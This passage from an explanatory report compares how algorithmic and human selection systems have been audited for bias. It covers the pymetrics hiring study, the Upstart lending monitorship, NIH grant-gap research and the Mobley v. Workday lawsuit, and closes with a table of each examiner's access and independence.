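Bommasani and colleagues also used the records to follow individuals from one employer to the next. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 42 per cent of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The observed figures were also well above the researchers' own baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position.

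An audit of one employer can't detect this, however good its data. Suppose three employers each reject 50 of the same 100 applicants.

| | If the employers decide independently | If they use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by each employer | 50 | 50 |
| Rejected by all three | About 12 | 50 |

Each employer sees 50 rejections in both cases, and its impact ratios could be identical too. Only someone who can match applicants across employers would notice that half of them had no chance anywhere. The vendor can match them, but a New York audit of its pooled data wouldn't reveal the pattern, because the auditor counts outcomes by group and doesn't track individual applicants.

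The vendor's process made repeated rejection more likely. It stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application a person made in that time. Twelve of the games were the same for all positions, and different employers shared 42 of the models.

It is harder to say how much of the repetition is unfair, because a weak applicant will fail repeatedly even if every employer judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pattern is specific to algorithmic hiring, and compare it with Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applicants. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored matched what independent decisions would predict. But Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ a great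 deal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from the effect of those differences.

A simulation gives a better idea of how much applicants' results depended on where they applied. The vendor ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But if people applied only to positions linked by shared applicants to their past choices, they would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

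The research depended on the vendor's consent. The agreement gave pymetrics no right to edit, restrict or veto the research, which makes it much more independent than an audit an employer commissions. But access ended in December 2025, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They recommend that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give such access.

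### A lender and its monitor

Upstart, an American company whose software assesses personal loan applicants, agreed to a closer inspection after public criticism. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center compared Upstart's loan offers to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. The test couldn't show how real applicants fared.

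To find that out, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed on an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which published four reports between 2021 and 2024. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their race, so the firm estimated it from surnames and addresses. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can still show a large gap between groups.

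The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate. It then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's purpose about equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Developers search for one by training many versions of a model and comparing their accuracy and approval rates. New York doesn't require its auditors to do this kind of search, and they couldn't do it without a vendor's cooperation.

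Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes an impasse between the firm and Upstart over how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up before an alternative model stops being a realistic substitute.

An invented example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose a lender's current model approves 40 per cent of White applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. An alternative model raises the approval rate for Black applicants to 34 per cent and the ratio to 0.85, but the default rate rises from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent. With 10,000 loans under each model, the difference in default rates has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a monitor could fairly call the two models indistinguishable on defaults. The lender could reply that the extra 0.1 points, if real, means another $1 million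 of defaulted loans for every $1 billion lent. More data would narrow the uncertainty, but someone would still have to judge how many extra defaults a lender should accept for a smaller gap in approval rates.

### Racial gaps in NIH grants

Researchers have had good data on grant selection at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for years and still disagree about what causes its gaps. NIH knows the race of most applicants and keeps records of both rejected and successful proposals. People rather than software make the selection decisions.

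*Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011) analysed 83,188 applications for the NIH's main research grant from 2000 to 2006. Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than White applicants to win funding. Among applicants with similar education, training, publications, earlier grants and employers, the gap was still 10 points. Proposals with strong review scores were equally likely to be funded whatever the applicant's race, which suggests that the gap mostly arose before the final decision.

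In *Topic Choice Contributes to the Lower Rate of NIH Awards to African-American/Black Scientists*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) examined six stages of the NIH funding process, using applications from 2011 to 2015. They found racial differences at three stages: topic choice, the decision on which proposals a panel would discuss, and panel scores. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which was funded less often than work on biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for over 20 per cent of the gap in award rates.

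Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), at NIH, reanalysed the data and found that applications on the topics Black applicants favoured got similar review scores to others, but tended to go to NIH institutes that funded a smaller share of the applications they received. On this account, the way NIH divides its budget explains the lower success of these topics better than reviewers' preferences do.

That still leaves most of the gap, and one experiment tested whether knowing the applicant's identity contributes to it. In *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Redacting Grant Applicant Identifiers on Peer Review Outcomes*, Nakamura and colleagues (2021) had reviewers score 1,200 past applications, both as submitted and with identifying details removed. White applicants scored better than Black applicants in the original versions. Removing the details cut the difference by about half, because White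 applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same.

Reviewers may have been giving White applicants extra credit for reputation, or those applicants' proposals may have relied more on their track records and so lost more from redaction. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and reviewers could still sometimes guess who had written a redacted proposal.

Controlling for topic has a similar drawback to controlling for track record. An auditor who compares only proposals on the same topic misses any bias in how the agency divides money between topics. But if she controls for nothing, she may blame reviewers for differences that arose long before anyone applied.

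In January 2025, NIH reviewers stopped giving separate numerical scores for the investigator and the institution. They now judge whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project. NIH made the change partly to reduce the influence of reputation.

### What a lawsuit can obtain

In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are using a court case to seek evidence that no audit has given them about the software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment platform. He sued the company in 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to the company's own figures.

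Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let those about unequal effects continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age claims to join, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she again denied most of Workday's request to dismiss the case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). In September the applicants asked to represent much larger groups defined by race, sex, age and disability. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that suing individually would be too expensive to be realistic.

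The plaintiffs also argue that Workday applied common screening logic for all its customers, so a court could decide once whether the tools had unequal effects. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes this as their central claim. Workday replied on 10 November 2026 that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data and worked only if a customer switched them on. It says employers made every decision, and it has asked the judge to dissolve the age group. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

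The gaps in the pymetrics study varied widely from one position to another, which supports Workday's view that a court has to look job by job. But different models from one vendor rejected many of the same people, which supports the applicants' view that a vendor can have an effect no single employer's records would show. Workday's products work differently, so neither finding establishes what they do.

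The lawsuit has revealed information that New York's law did not. In its defence, Workday divided the employers named in applicants' statements into 112 that had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that hadn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The student investigators in New York could not find out this much about the 373 employers with no published audit. The applicants' statistical expert also received data through the court process from Workday, which holds records across employers, whereas New York's law places duties only on the employers.

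Workday says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that used the feature and employers that didn't. Those reports could look the same even if the feature had a large effect. If 10 of every 100 applications led to an interview without the feature and only 3 did with it, the feature would have cut the chance of an interview by 70%, but almost everyone in both groups would still report rejection or silence. A better test would compare similar applicants at the same employers before and after they turned the feature on.

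A court can't order a company to hand over information it never collected. Workday says that the data contain no ages, that the applicants' expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. More than 15,000 people have joined the case on the basis of age. Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. These are Workday's claims, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

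### Access, independence and consequences

| Case | Who chose the examiner | What the examiner could use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York employers' audits | The employer | Selection or scoring rates by group | Employers need not act on the results |
| State review of the city | The Comptroller's office | City records, test calls and 32 published audits | The city accepted most recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond complaints |
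| pymetrics study | The researchers, with the vendor's consent | Four years of scores, linked by applicant | Recommendations to regulators and lawmakers |
| Upstart monitorship | The company and two advocacy groups | The lending model and applicants' data | No agreement on an alternative model |
| NIH studies | Mostly NIH itself | Successful and rejected proposals, with applicants' race | New review criteria in 2025 |
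| *Mobley v. Workday* | The applicants and their lawyers | Evidence that Workday must disclose | No ruling on discrimination so far |

Few auditors had both independence and access. The New York students were independent of employers but could see only public websites, while NIH's researchers had nearly complete records of a system run by their own agency or its funder. The pymetrics team had both for a time because a company gave them access. Upstart's monitor came close to having both, since Upstart's critics helped choose it and it could test alternatives to the model.

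Access and independence did not give examiners the power to change the systems they examined. Upstart could decline its monitor's advice, and New York's employers can ignore their own audits. NIH could rewrite its review criteria because it ran the system it was studying, but it did so more than 13 years after Ginther and colleagues reported the gap. Testing whether the new criteria help will require comparing scores and awards before and after January 2025, while accounting for any other changes in who applied and how much money the institutes had.
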